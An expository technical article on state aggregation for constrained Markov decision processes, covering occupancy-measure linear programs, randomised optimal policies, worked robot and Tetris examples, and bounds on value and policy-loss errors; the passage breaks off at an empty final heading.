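# State aggregation for constrained planning and the errors it introduces

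## Constrained planning and the idea of grouping states

State aggregation makes a large planning problem smaller by treating groups of similar situations as one. Constrained planning is the search for the plan with the highest expected reward among those that keep some other expected total, such as fuel, time or collisions, within a limit. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) gives the example of an aeroplane route that burns as little fuel as possible while avoiding bad weather and meeting a timetable. Exact methods for such problems become impractical as the number of situations grows, which is why they are grouped. However, a group has a single value for fuel use or collision risk even when its members' values differ, so a plan that appears to stay within a limit may exceed it.

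### Markov decision processes

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, explain it with an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. A state describes the whole system at one moment, including where the robot is, whether mail is waiting and whether someone has asked for coffee. In each state the robot takes an action, and the outcome is partly random. A move to the next room might succeed 90% of the time and leave the robot where it was the other 10%. The model gives the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and the reward $r(s,a)$.

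The Markov assumption is that the present state holds everything that helps to predict the next one, so a planner can ignore how the system got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a randomised one draws an action with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. To compare policies over an unlimited future, planners commonly add up the rewards after scaling down each later step by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

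$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\cdots\big].$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ when the system follows policy $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Work on robots often drops the discount, since a task such as a delivery has a natural end. In *Planning using hierarchical constrained Markov decision processes*, Feyzabadi and Carpin (2017) instead assume a goal that the robot can reach from every state and after which no further cost accrues.

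### Adding a budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has one or more costs $c_i(s,a)$ besides the reward, each with a budget $B_i$. The task is to maximise the expected total reward $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_{c_i}(\pi)\le B_i$ for every $i$, where $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $i$, computed in the same way. A policy that meets every budget is feasible. Each budget limits an average over many runs, so a single run can go far over it.

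Without a budget, a planner can find the best action in each state from the values of the states that follow, and the same policy is best wherever the system starts. A budget links the states, because risk taken in one leaves less risk allowed in others. As Feyzabadi and Carpin note, the best policy then depends on where the system is likely to start.

The standard exact method works with visits instead of policies. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The full set of these numbers is the occupancy measure. Let $q(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$. The planner then solves this linear program, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give in an equivalent form:

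$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a}x(s,a)=q(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s,$$

$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le B_i\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The middle equation is a conservation rule, which says that visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Schmalz and Trevizan describe the undiscounted version as a network flow, in which one unit enters at the start and must reach the goal. The last line adds up the cost of all visits and compares it with the budget.

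Working with visits helps because total reward and total cost are both linear in $x$. They are not linear in the policy, because the chance of reaching a distant state involves the product of the action probabilities at all the steps before it. Optimising over policies directly is generally a nonconvex problem, but it has an equivalent convex form, a property that Belomestny and colleagues call hidden convexity. Some papers, such as *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024), multiply $x$ by $1-\gamma$ so that the visits add up to 1, which changes the solution only by that factor.

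Reading a policy off the solution takes one division per action:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

If the solution has three expected visits to a state where the action is a left turn and one where it is a right turn, the policy turns left in that state with probability 0.75. The formula is undefined for a state with no expected visits, but the policy never gets there, so any action will do.

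### Why the best policy may toss a coin

An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic best policy if there are no budgets, but may not have one if there are. Schmalz and Trevizan give the example of a commuter who wants to reach work as fast as possible with an average price of at most 15 and an average effort of at most 10. The commuter can run, take a taxi, or walk to a station where half the trains are cancelled. The unique best policy is to run or take a taxi with probability 0.5 each, which uses up both budgets exactly. Running every day would exceed the effort budget, and taking a taxi every day would exceed the price budget.

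The occupancy measures form a shape whose corners are deterministic policies, and a linear objective always has an optimum at a corner. A budget cuts through that shape and creates new corners, which lie between the old ones and so correspond to mixtures of deterministic policies. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that a feasible problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With a single budget, a planner therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

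A policy of this kind still depends only on the current state, which is enough for the standard CMDP but not for every variant. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds limits on the onward cost from intermediate states. Under these limits, a policy that uses history can earn strictly more reward than any policy that does not.

### How fast the problem grows

The linear program has one variable for every pair of state and action. Solvers take time polynomial in the size of the program, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. The office robot of Boutilier and colleagues has five possible locations, five levels of tidiness in the laboratory and four yes-or-no features, which makes $5\times5\times2^4=400$ states. One more yes-or-no feature would double that to 800. Physical systems have features with many more than two values. A grid with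 100 values on each of six axes, say three for position and three for velocity, has $100^6$ states, which is a trillion. With four actions per state, the program has four trillion variables, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes 32 terabytes.

Much smaller problems are already difficult. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid and about 10 million on a 100 × 100 grid. One outdoor map used by Feyzabadi and Carpin, with at most four actions per cell, leads to more than 65,000 variables. A planner can handle that many if it computes the policy once, in advance, but a robot that has to replan whenever its surroundings change may not have time.

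Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm CARL finds exact solutions without solving the full linear program. It assigns a weight to each constrained cost, solves the resulting problem without budgets, adjusts the weights and then mixes the best deterministic policies. It uses heuristic search, which concentrates on promising states and leaves many others unexamined. CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems, while the best earlier methods, which solve a series of growing linear programs, solved 808. It did especially well on problems with only one budget or few binding budgets. But it still searches among ground states, the states of the original problem, and the number it has to examine depends on the quality of its heuristic.

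### Aggregation step by step

Aggregation replaces the ground states with a smaller set. The planner first assigns each ground state to exactly one cluster. On the six-axis grid, merging each run of ten neighbouring values on every axis leaves ten values per axis, which gives a million clusters of a million ground states each. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) warns that grouping states that differ too much can lead to highly suboptimal policies.

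Every ground state then gets a cluster weight $w(s)$, and the weights within each cluster are probabilities that add up to 1. Li and Bertsekas (2025) call them disaggregation probabilities in *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming*. Equal weights are the simplest choice. At the other extreme, a planner can put all the weight on one representative state.

With the weights fixed, the planner computes averages. For a cluster $k$, an action $a$ and a possible next cluster $l$:

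$$\bar r(k,a)=\sum_{s\in k}w(s)\,r(s,a),\qquad \bar c_i(k,a)=\sum_{s\in k}w(s)\,c_i(s,a),$$

$$\bar P(l\mid k,a)=\sum_{s\in k}w(s)\sum_{s'\in l}P(s'\mid s,a).$$

*Projection Abstractions in Planning Under the Lenses of Abstractions for MDPs* (2024) defines rewards and transitions this way, and also gives a version in which the weights vary by action, which can improve the approximation. Starting probabilities need no weights because the planner can add them up within each cluster. Feyzabadi and Carpin copy the budgets from the ground problem and relax them only if the reduced problem has no solution.

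Averaging transitions over a cluster discards the history that could show which state the agent is in. Suppose a corridor of two cells is merged into one cluster with equal weights. A robot that enters at one end and walks through always leaves after exactly two steps. In the cluster model it leaves with probability 0.5 at every step, so it might be gone after one step or still be there after ten. The average stay is correct, but the distribution of stays is not. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a five-state example in which the correct probabilities for a merged state depend on earlier actions, so no single set of probabilities reproduces the ground problem. Fixing the weights produces a valid MDP, but it only approximates the original. Schmidt and colleagues compare averaging with two kinds of model that keep the extremes within a cluster,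 which allows worst-case estimates but is more cautious.

The reduced problem is itself a CMDP, and the planner solves the same linear program with clusters in place of states. On the six-axis grid with four actions, this reduces the number of variables from four trillion to four million. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) derives the smaller program by projecting the larger one onto the clusters. The projection yields a proper set of conservation rules only when each state belongs to a single cluster. If states belong partly to several clusters, the program needs a correction.

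The last step is to carry the policy back to the ground states, and there are two common ways to do it. Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, assign each ground state the action that the solution gives for its cluster, so the policy is ready to execute. In Feyzabadi and Carpin's system, the clusters are regions of a map, and a cluster-level action means "go to that neighbouring region". A low-level planner then works out the moves within the current region, and the process repeats when the robot enters the next one. To estimate the cluster figures, they place a simulated robot at a uniformly random cell of the region, send it along a shortest path to the border, and average the costs and exits over many runs.

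States in the same cluster do not have to share an action. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) describes a scheme in which each step of the reduced problem starts in a cluster, draws a ground state according to the weights, makes a ground transition and returns to a cluster. In their equations, Li and Bertsekas choose the action after the draw, so it can depend on the ground state. They use the resulting values to guide a search from the actual ground state, and they bound the error in those values for problems without budgets.

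### A warehouse zone in numbers

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a warehouse zone of 100 cells. One cell, at a blind corner, has a 0.5 chance of collision per visit, and the other 99 are safe. The short route takes 10 steps and passes through the dangerous cell once, while a detour of 14 steps avoids it. The robot has to cross in as few steps as possible, without discounting, within a budget of 0.1 expected collisions per crossing.

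The exact solution is a randomised policy. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, it needs $14-4p$ steps on average and has $0.5p$ expected collisions. The budget limits $p to at most 0.2, so the best feasible policy takes the short route one time in five and averages 13.2 steps. Each trip by the short route still has 0.5 expected collisions, which is allowed because the budget limits only the average over all trips.

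Now let the whole zone be one cluster with equal weights. Its average risk is $0.5/100=0.005$ collisions per step. Suppose the reduced problem treats a crossing as a single action lasting 10 steps. The predicted risk is then $10\times0.005=0.05$, half the budget, so the planner accepts the crossing every time. A low-level planner that minimises steps will take the short route, where the true risk is 0.5, ten times the prediction and five times the budget.

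The predicted travel time of 10 steps, however, is exactly right, so checking only the reward predicted by the reduced problem would reveal no error.

| Route | Steps | True expected collisions | Predicted with one cluster | Predicted with the dangerous cell split off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Detour | 14 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |

The average even ranks the routes in the wrong order. At 0.005 per step, the detour appears riskier because it is longer, although it carries no risk.

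Better weights would help, but the right ones depend on the route. The short route visits ten cells once each, so weights of 0.1 on those cells give the correct risk of 0.05 per step and 0.5 per crossing. For the detour, the dangerous cell should have weight zero. The planner has to fix the weights before it solves the reduced problem, when the robot's route is still unknown.

Averaging transitions one step at a time can also distort the predicted length of the crossing. If only one of the 100 cells bordered the exit, the robot would appear to leave the zone with probability 0.01 per step. The planner would then predict a stay of 100 steps, which is ten times too long, and a risk of $100\times0.005=0.5$, which is correct only by accident.

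Making the dangerous cell its own cluster corrects the risk figures. The other 99 cells have an average risk of zero and the dangerous cell has a risk of 0.5, so the planner counts the true risk of any plan that enters it. If the planner also stores the lengths of the two routes, the linear program recovers the exact policy of one short crossing in five. The split adds only one state to the reduced problem. However, it doesn't correct the transitions among the 99 safe cells, which still share one set of averages, and someone must find the dangerous cell in the ground data before the cells are averaged.

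## Bounds on lost value, from the 1970s to 2026

Since the 1970s, researchers have bounded the error in a cluster's predicted value and the reward a planner can lose by acting on that prediction. Their results cover problems without budgets, where only the reward matters. The benchmark is the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can collect from ground state $s$.

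### From discretisation to adaptive clusters

Aggregation began as a practical necessity. If a state includes a continuous quantity, such as the water level of a reservoir, a computer can't store a value for every level, so the planner has to use a finite set of levels. RAND's *Discretizing Dynamic Programs* describes a procedure for constructing such finite approximations.

Whitt bounded the error from state aggregation in *Approximations of Dynamic Programs I* (1978). Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, explain that he used one representative state per cluster and extend his bounds to any choice of cluster weights. Whitt's sequel, *Approximations of Dynamic Programs, II*, replaces the state space with a subset and defines two reduced problems with different rewards. The true optimal value lies between the optimal values of these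 two problems, so the gap between them bounds the error even though the true value is unknown.

Clusters can also speed up an exact calculation. Bertsekas and Castanon (1989), in *Adaptive Aggregation Methods for Infinite Horizon Dynamic Programming*, used them to evaluate a fixed policy, which means solving $n$ linear equations for the values of $n$ ground states. Solving them directly takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. The usual alternative is to start from a guess and repeatedly recompute every state's value from the values of its successors. Each round takes little computation, but it may shrink the error only by the factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, it can take nearly 700 rounds to make the error a thousand times smaller.

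Their method interrupts these rounds with aggregation steps. At each step, the planner computes every state's residual, which is the amount by which one more round would change its value. It divides the range of residuals into $m$ equal intervals and clusters the states whose residuals fall in the same interval. Then it solves a small problem in which each cluster's reward is its average residual, and adds the resulting correction to the value of every state in the cluster. The residuals change between aggregation steps, so the planner forms new clusters each time.

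The residuals that remain after a correction come partly from differences within clusters, which contribute a spread of at most $2/m$ times the original spread, where $m$ is the number of clusters. The rest depends on how well the clusters fit the transitions, and it can make the calculation unstable. Bertsekas and Castanon therefore added safeguards that force the residuals to shrink. They could not prove convergence without these safeguards, although their experiments seldom needed them. To show why the clusters should change, they consider a system in which every state leads only to itself. No method with fixed clusters can converge faster than $\gamma$ per round in this system, but the adaptive method multiplies the error by at most $2\gamma/m$ at each aggregation step. With 20 clusters and $\gamma=0.99$, at most a tenth of the error remains after each step.

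The final values are exact, so this use of clusters needs no bound on the value error. But the planner has to store a value for every ground state, which is impossible for the trillion-state grid in the first section.

### How far the predicted value can be off

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy store only one number $v_k$ per cluster. Their algorithm repeatedly draws a ground state from the cluster according to the cluster weights, calculates the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value, and moves $v_k$ a little towards the result. They proved that the numbers converge to the unique solution of

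$$v_k=\sum_{s\in k}w(s)\,\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{k(s')}\Big],$$

where $k(s')$ is the cluster that contains $s'$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the optimal values of two ground states in the same cluster. Then, for every ground state,

$$\big|v_{k(s)}-V^*(s)\big|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=2$, the value error is at most 40, even though values within a cluster differ by at most 2. A planner that knew the optimal values could give each cluster the midpoint of its range and be off by at most 1. The bound is much larger because the value of a cluster depends on the values of the clusters that follow it, so an error at one step can recur at every later step.

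Li and Bertsekas prove the bound by showing that the solution lies between two sets of values, adapting an argument from a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. Let $H$ be the operation that takes any set of cluster values and returns the right-hand side of the equation above. It is monotone, meaning that raising a cluster value never lowers a result. It is also a contraction, meaning that if two sets of cluster values differ by at most $d$, the results differ by at most $\gamma d$. Applying $H$ repeatedly therefore converges to the same solution $v$ from any starting values.

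Now start from the values

$$u_k=\min_{s\in k}V^*(s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the numerical example, $u_k$ is at most 40 above the optimal value of any state in the cluster. Applying $H$ takes one step of planning, so the 40 shrinks to $0.95\times40=38$, and what remains is the average of $V^*$ over the cluster. This average is at most 2 above the cluster's minimum. The result is therefore at most the minimum plus $2+38=40$, which is $u_k$ again. In symbols,

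$$(Hu)_k\le\min_{s\in k}V^*(s)+\varepsilon+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}=u_k.$$

Since $H$ is monotone and does not raise $u$, applying it repeatedly never raises the values. They converge to $v$, so $v_k\le u_k$. The same argument from below, starting from the maximum of $V^*$ in each cluster minus $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, shows that $v_k$ is at least this starting value. Together the two inequalities give the bound.

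The proof doesn't depend on the cluster weights, because a weighted average over a cluster lies between the cluster's minimum and maximum whatever the weights are. The bound is therefore very general, but it can't be used to distinguish good weights from bad ones.

Another difficulty is that $\varepsilon$ depends on $V^*$, which the planner is trying to find. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out that the ideal clusters would be slices of $V^*$, with states worth between 0 and $\varepsilon$ in one cluster, states worth between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ in the next, and so on. The planner would have to solve the original problem first to form these clusters.

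### Overlapping clusters and clusters built from features

The 1996 bound applies to hard aggregation, in which every ground state belongs to exactly one cluster. Li and Bertsekas extend it to soft aggregation, in which a state can belong partly to several clusters, in a 2025 paper they revised in May 2026. For example, a state near a border might belong 70% to one cluster and 30% to its neighbour. Its predicted value is then 70% of the first cluster's value plus 30% of the second's, which avoids a sudden jump at the border.

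In feature-based aggregation, the planner describes states by a few features and selects representative combinations of feature values. Each cluster consists of the ground states that share one of these combinations. Some ground states may not belong to any cluster, so the planner interpolates their values between clusters.

For all these schemes the bound is still $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but $\varepsilon$ now covers every pair of states that belong, even slightly, to the same cluster. A cluster may put weight only on ground states that belong to it at least partly. Hard aggregation as described in the first section always satisfies this condition. In the general scheme, the designer chooses weights and memberships separately, so the choices can violate it.

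Li and Bertsekas illustrate this case with a system of two states, neither of which ever leads to the other. In a version restated with rewards, state 1 earns nothing and state 2 earns 1 at every step, so with $\gamma=0.95$ their true values are 0 and 20. Cluster X puts all its weight on state 1 and cluster Y on state 2, but state 1 belongs to Y and state 2 to X. The reduced problem therefore alternates between the two states, collecting 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which gives X a value of about 9.74 and Y about 10.26. State 1 takes its predicted value from Y, so it gets 10.26 instead of 0, and state 2 gets 9.74 instead of 20. Yet each cluster has only one member, so $\varepsilon=0$ and the error bound from the formula would be zero.

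Even a tiny correct membership satisfies the condition, but the resulting bound may be useless. Suppose each state belongs 99% to the cluster whose weight is on that state and 1% to the other. The value error is then about 2.9. Since both states belong to both clusters, $\varepsilon$ is 20 and the bound is 400, although every value in this problem must lie between 0 and 20. Li and Bertsekas acknowledge that their bound "can be quite poor", because it depends on which states belong to a cluster but not on how strongly they belong.

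The same formula holds for some problems in which the agent can't observe the state. Such an agent plans with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. *Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (2025) contains a bound of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how much the optimal value varies among beliefs that contribute to the same representative.

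### When the states in a cluster must share an action

In the equation for $v_k$, the planner picks the best action for each ground state and then averages the results. The averaged model from the first section uses a single action for all states in a cluster, so the bound of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ can fail for it.

Suppose a robot never leaves a cluster of two rooms. In one room, pressing the left button earns 1 and pressing the right button earns nothing. In the other room, the rewards are reversed. With $\gamma=0.95$, both rooms have an optimal value of 20, so $\varepsilon=0$. With equal weights, however, each button has an average reward of 0.5, and the averaged model predicts a value of 10.

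Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, add the missing term. In the notation used so far, their bound on the value error is

$$\frac{\varepsilon+\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

To find $\delta$, they assign each cluster the best single value and do one step of planning twice, once with a separate action for each ground state and once with a shared action. The largest difference between the two cluster averages is $\delta$. In the two rooms it is $1-0.5=0.5$, so the bound is 10, which equals the value error. They also illustrate the problem with a grid in which a coarse cluster forces the agent to randomise, so it may stall on its way to the goal. Splitting the cluster removes this need.

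Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ depend on the unknown $V^*$, so Guan and colleagues also derive a bound that a planner can compute. Starting from the predicted cluster values, the planner does one exact planning step at every ground state and records the largest resulting change. The value error is at most this change divided by $1-\gamma$. In the two rooms, the predicted value of 10 becomes $1+0.95\times10=10.5$ after one exact step. The change of 0.5 gives a bound of 10, which again equals the actual error. Computing the bound requires a pass over all the ground states, which aggregation was meant to avoid, but a single pass takes far less computation than solving the ground problem.

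### From predicted value to the reward actually earned

A bound on the value error limits how far the planner's computed values can be from the true values. The loss from executing the resulting policy is a separate quantity and can be much larger than the value error.

The standard result concerns the greedy policy, which looks one step ahead from the actual ground state. It takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted predicted value. For this policy, written $\pi$, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that

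$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\le\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from repeated mistakes. Suppose again that predicted values can be off by 40. At a single step, the discounted future value could be overestimated by $0.95\times40=38$ for the action the greedy policy chooses and underestimated by 38 for the best action, so the choice can lose up to 76 in value. If the policy loses 76 at every step, the discounted total is $76/(1-0.95)=1{,}520$.

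Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a four-state example where this happens. Cluster A contains $A_1$ and $A_2$, and cluster B contains $B_1$ and $B_2$.

- $A_1$ leads only to itself and earns nothing.
- $A_2$ leads to $A_1$ and loses 2 on the way.
- $B_2$ leads to $B_1$ and earns 2 on the way.
- At $B_1$ the agent can move to $A_1$ for free, or stay and pay a charge just below 76.

The optimal values of the four states are 0, −2, 0 and 2, so $\varepsilon=2$. With all the weight on $A_2$ and $B_2$, the reduced problem repeats the one-off loss forever in cluster A and the one-off gain forever in cluster B, giving the clusters values of −40 and 40. From $B_1$, moving to A appears to be worth $0.95\times(-40)=-38$. Staying appears to be worth 38 minus the charge, which is slightly more than −38. The greedy policy therefore stays and incurs a charge of nearly 76 at every step, for a total of nearly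 1,520, although it could have left without charge. At a charge of exactly 76 the two actions tie, and a planner that breaks the tie by staying loses the full 1,520.

So no one can improve the formula without further assumptions. The bound is also often too weak to be useful. If the highest and lowest one-step rewards differ by $R$, no policy can lose more than $R/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20R$ at $\gamma=0.95$. A bound of 1,520 is therefore informative only if $R$ is more than 76. In general, the loss bound is informative only if optimal values within a cluster agree to within about 2.6% of $R$ at $\gamma=0.95$, or about 0.5% at $\gamma=0.99$. Petrik's *Robust Approximate Optimization for Large Scale Planning Problems* likewise reports that existing error bounds can be inadequate when the discount factor is close to 1, and that results on aggregation in linear programming led to tighter ones.

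Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the wide margin distressing but thought that real applications would rarely come close to the worst case. They tried their algorithm on Tetris, where the $20\times10$ board alone has $2^{200}$ configurations. They described each configuration by the height of the wall and the number of holes in it, which gives at most $21\times201=4{,}221$ clusters. With their discount factor of 0.9999, the loss bound would be about 200 million rows if optimal values within a cluster differed by one cleared row.

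The resulting player cleared an average of 32 rows per game, compared with 31 for a simple hand-written strategy based on the same two features. This is reassuring about the algorithm, but we can infer little about the loss from it because nobody knew the score of the best possible policy.

### Choosing the cluster weights

The player that averaged 32 rows took its sample states, and hence its cluster weights, from games played by the hand-written strategy. A second player used the same clusters but sampled artificially generated walls, and averaged 11 rows. The worst-case bound is the same for both players, so it does not reflect the threefold difference in score. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy concluded that the weights matter a great deal, but had no theory of how to choose them.

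Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, supplied part of one. He first showed that equal weights don't solve the problem. His example is a larger version of the four-state system, in which each cluster has one state like $A_1$ or $B_1$ and many like $A_2$ or $B_2$. A small chance of a random restart makes every state reachable from every other. The system spends nearly all its time in $A_1$ and $B_1$, but under equal weights the many rarely visited states dominate the averages. With enough of these states, the loss comes arbitrarily close to the two-factor bound.

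His remedy is to weight each ground state by how often the greedy policy visits it in the long run. Let $\mu(s)$ be the long-run fraction of time that the policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and set the weights in each cluster in proportion to $\mu$. Then

$$\sum_s\mu(s)\,v_{k(s)}=\sum_s\mu(s)\,V^{\pi}(s).$$

The predicted values may be wrong for individual states, but their average over the policy's visits equals the average reward the policy goes on to collect. Equal weights do not guarantee this. In the four-state example, the prediction for $B_1$ is 40, while the policy collects about −1,520.

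The rest of the argument is short. The same average is also equal to that of the one-step lookahead values, the sums that the greedy policy maximises. These are within $0.95\times40=38$ of the optimal values, because the discount shrinks the value error by a factor of $\gamma$. The policy's average loss is therefore at most 38:

$$\sum_s\mu(s)\big[V^*(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\big]\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

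| Discount factor, with $\varepsilon=2$ | Bound on value error | Bound on greedy policy's loss, any weights | Bound on average loss, visit-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 360 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 1,520 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 39,600 | 198 |

The last two columns measure slightly different things. The bound for arbitrary weights holds from every starting state, whereas Van Roy's applies to an average over the states the policy visits, so the loss from a rarely visited state could exceed that bound. The difference matters less as $\gamma$ approaches 1 because, if every state is reachable from every other, the starting state has less influence on a policy's average reward per step.

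More seriously, the definition is circular. The weights depend on the greedy policy, which depends on the predicted values, which depend on the weights. The warehouse example had the same problem. Van Roy notes that the circular equation may have no solution. Even if it has one, the bound applies only if the policy keeps visiting every cluster, since the weights in an unvisited cluster would be undefined.

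Van Roy removes both obstacles by replacing the greedy policy with one that usually takes the apparently best action but gives every action some probability. A solution then always exists, and the policy visits every state. The exploration adds some loss, which the designer can make as small as desired. If this added loss is at most 0.1 per step, the bound on the average loss in the example rises from 38 to $38+0.1/0.05=40$.

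There is still no reliable way to compute the solution. A form of temporal-difference learning, which updates predicted values along a simulated run, samples states as often as its current policy visits them, so if it converges, the result satisfies the equation. But Van Roy had no proof that it converges, and he knew of no other algorithm guaranteed to work on a broad class of problems.

Visit-based weights also help when there is no discounting and the aim is the highest average reward per step. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound for arbitrary weights grows without limit, even as a loss per step. Van Roy's bound becomes $\varepsilon$ plus the loss from exploration, where $\varepsilon$ now measures how much states in a cluster differ in their long-run advantage over the average.

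Ortner, in *Pseudometrics for State Aggregation in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, bounds the undiscounted loss for clusters with equal weights and shared actions. The bound replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$ with the mixing time, which is the expected number of steps until the system reaches a state drawn at random according to its long-run frequencies. If the mixing time is long, the loss can be much larger than with discounting. Suppose a machine switches between two modes with probability 0.001 per step in each direction. If averaging raises the probability of leaving one mode to 0.003, the predicted share of time in that mode falls from 50% to 25%. At a discount factor of 0.95, the same error would matter little, because the machine would rarely switch before discounting made later rewards negligible.

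## Why a small error can break a constraint, results since 1991

The bounds in the previous section limit the reward that a planner loses by relying on clusters when there is no budget. With a budget, each policy must also pass a check, and a small error can change whether it passes. Suppose the budget is 5, and the planner can choose a fast policy with a reward of 80 and a true cost of 4.95, or a slow one with a reward of 50 and a true cost of 5. If the reduced problem predicts a reward of 79.9 for the fast policy, the planner still chooses it. If it predicts a cost of 5.05, the planner has to reject the fast policy and earns 50 instead of 80. Mixing the two would not help, because every mixture would appear to cost more than 5. The opposite error is worse for safety, because a policy with a predicted cost of 4.95 and a true cost of 5.05 passes the check and then exceeds the budget.

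### Where the argument about reward fails

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) sets out the usual proof, for problems without budgets, that planning with a slightly wrong model loses little reward. Suppose the model's prediction of total reward is off by at most $E$ for every policy. The truly best policy then has a predicted reward of at least its true reward minus $E$. The planner chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward, so the chosen policy's predicted reward is at least that high. Its true reward may be lower than predicted by up to another $E$, so the planner loses at most $2E$.

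With a budget, the comparison between the two predicted rewards may fail because the reduced problem can slightly overestimate the cost of the truly best policy and so exclude it. The planner may then have to choose a much worse policy. The proof also does not bound the true cost of the chosen policy.

The proof in the previous section fails for a different reason. It uses ordinary dynamic programming, which relies on Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, whatever state the system reaches, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal for the problem that starts there.

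A total budget can violate this principle. Suppose a robot enters corridor A or corridor B with equal probability, and each corridor has a shortcut with an expected cost of 2. The shortcut earns 10 in A but only 1 in B. Skipping it has no reward or cost, and the overall budget is 1. The best policy always takes the shortcut in A and never in B, for an expected reward of 5 and an expected cost of 1. But a planner that started afresh in each corridor with a budget of 1 would take the shortcut only half the time in both, for an expected reward of 2.75.

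*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example in which the only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle. The constraints limit how often, on average, the system visits states and takes actions. The system is multichain, meaning it can end up in one of several groups of states that it never leaves. The difficulty disappears if every run has to meet the limit. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2012) keeps the limit on averages and restores a form of the principle by changing the constraint at later states. In the corridors, the onward budgets would be 2 in A and 0 in B. A planner could then treat each corridor separately, but it has to compare the corridors first to find these budgets.

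Another approach, used by the algorithm CARL, is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of cost and solve the problem without a budget. Any penalty between 0.5 and 5 gives the right answer in the corridors. However, if the budget is 0.5, the best policy takes the shortcut in A half the time, and the penalty has to be exactly 5. At that penalty, taking and refusing the shortcut are equally good, so the penalised problem doesn't determine the probability of taking it. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, shows that whenever the best policy has to randomise, the right penalty also makes other policies optimal for the penalised problem, including deterministic ones that don't solve the original problem.

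### The best policy depends on the start

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also gives a two-state example, restated here with costs, of how the starting state matters. An agent that starts on the left can stay there, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent that starts on the right gets a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Only the first step counts, and the cost budget is 0.

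Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left and $m$ the probability of moving right from there. The expected cost is $\beta m-(1-\beta)$, so for $\beta$ above 0.5 the best choice is

$$m=\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.6$ the agent should move two times in three, and at $\beta=0.8$ one time in four. If it always starts on the left, it is not allowed to move at all, because no credits offset the cost. An agent that uses the policy for $\beta=0.6$ when $\beta$ is really 0.8 has an expected cost of $0.8\times\tfrac23-0.2\approx0.33$, which is over the budget.

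Aggregation can hide a change in the starting probabilities. The planner adds them up within each cluster, so if the likely start shifts from one ground state to another in the same cluster, the reduced problem stays the same, even though the true cost of the policy may change.

### How far a policy's predicted cost can be off

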